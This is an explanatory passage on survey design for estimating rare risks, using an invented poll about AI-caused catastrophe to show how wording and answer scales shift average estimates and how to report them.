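Researchers can compare scales by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger says early data from a project led by Pavel Atanasov suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part. The full results don't seem to have appeared. In the meantime, anyone testing the effect of a list should keep the scale and examples the same in every version.

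### One question in three versions

To see how this could work, we can invent a survey about whether AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100. The researcher randomly assigns people to one of three descriptions of this event:

- **Packed:** AI causes such a catastrophe, or it does not.
- **Unpacked:** AI causes such a catastrophe through loss of control, an engineered disease, a war or any other route, or it does not.
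- **Balanced:** AI causes such a catastrophe through any of those routes, or it does not, because nobody builds AI that powerful, people keep it under control and prevent its misuse, the disasters it causes are smaller, or for any other reason.

A fourth group judges the four routes separately, and the researcher adds up the average answers for each route. To prevent double counting, the questions cover only the first catastrophe and its main cause. Half of each group answers in percentages and half as "1 in X", without example risks. The table shows all the average answers converted to percentages.

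| Version | Answered as a percentage | Answered as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | 5% | 2% |
| Unpacked | 8% | 3% |
| Balanced | 6% | 2.5% |
| Four routes judged separately, then summed | 15% | 6% |

The first three rows describe the same event, so the researcher could report that "average estimates ranged from 2% to 8%, depending on the wording and the answer scale". Listing the routes raised the average by half or slightly more, and asking for percentages more than doubled it. Describing both sides in detail removed at least half of the increase caused by the list.

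The sums of 6% and 15% belong in a separate sentence, because nobody gave them as an answer to the whole question. The report should also give each average's margin of error. If that is about one point, the difference between 5% and 8% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 5% and 6% could be. Reporting only a single average of the six answers to the whole question, about 4.4%, would leave out all of this.

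The researcher could then look for evidence about which reading is right by asking people in the packed group, after they answer, to list the routes they had considered. If few of them mention an engineered disease, the unpacked version probably reminded people of something they had missed. If nearly everyone mentions it, inflation becomes a better explanation. This wouldn't be conclusive, because people may think of new routes while writing the list.

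The answers range from 2% to 8% across these versions of the question, but the true risk could lie outside that range. The range can still help with a decision. 80,000 Hours quotes Karger's advice to check whether a conclusion changes with different forecasts. If a safety programme is worth its cost at any risk above 1%, a government that accepts this range can approve it without choosing between the versions. If the programme is worthwhile only above 5%, the decision depends on how the researcher asked the question.
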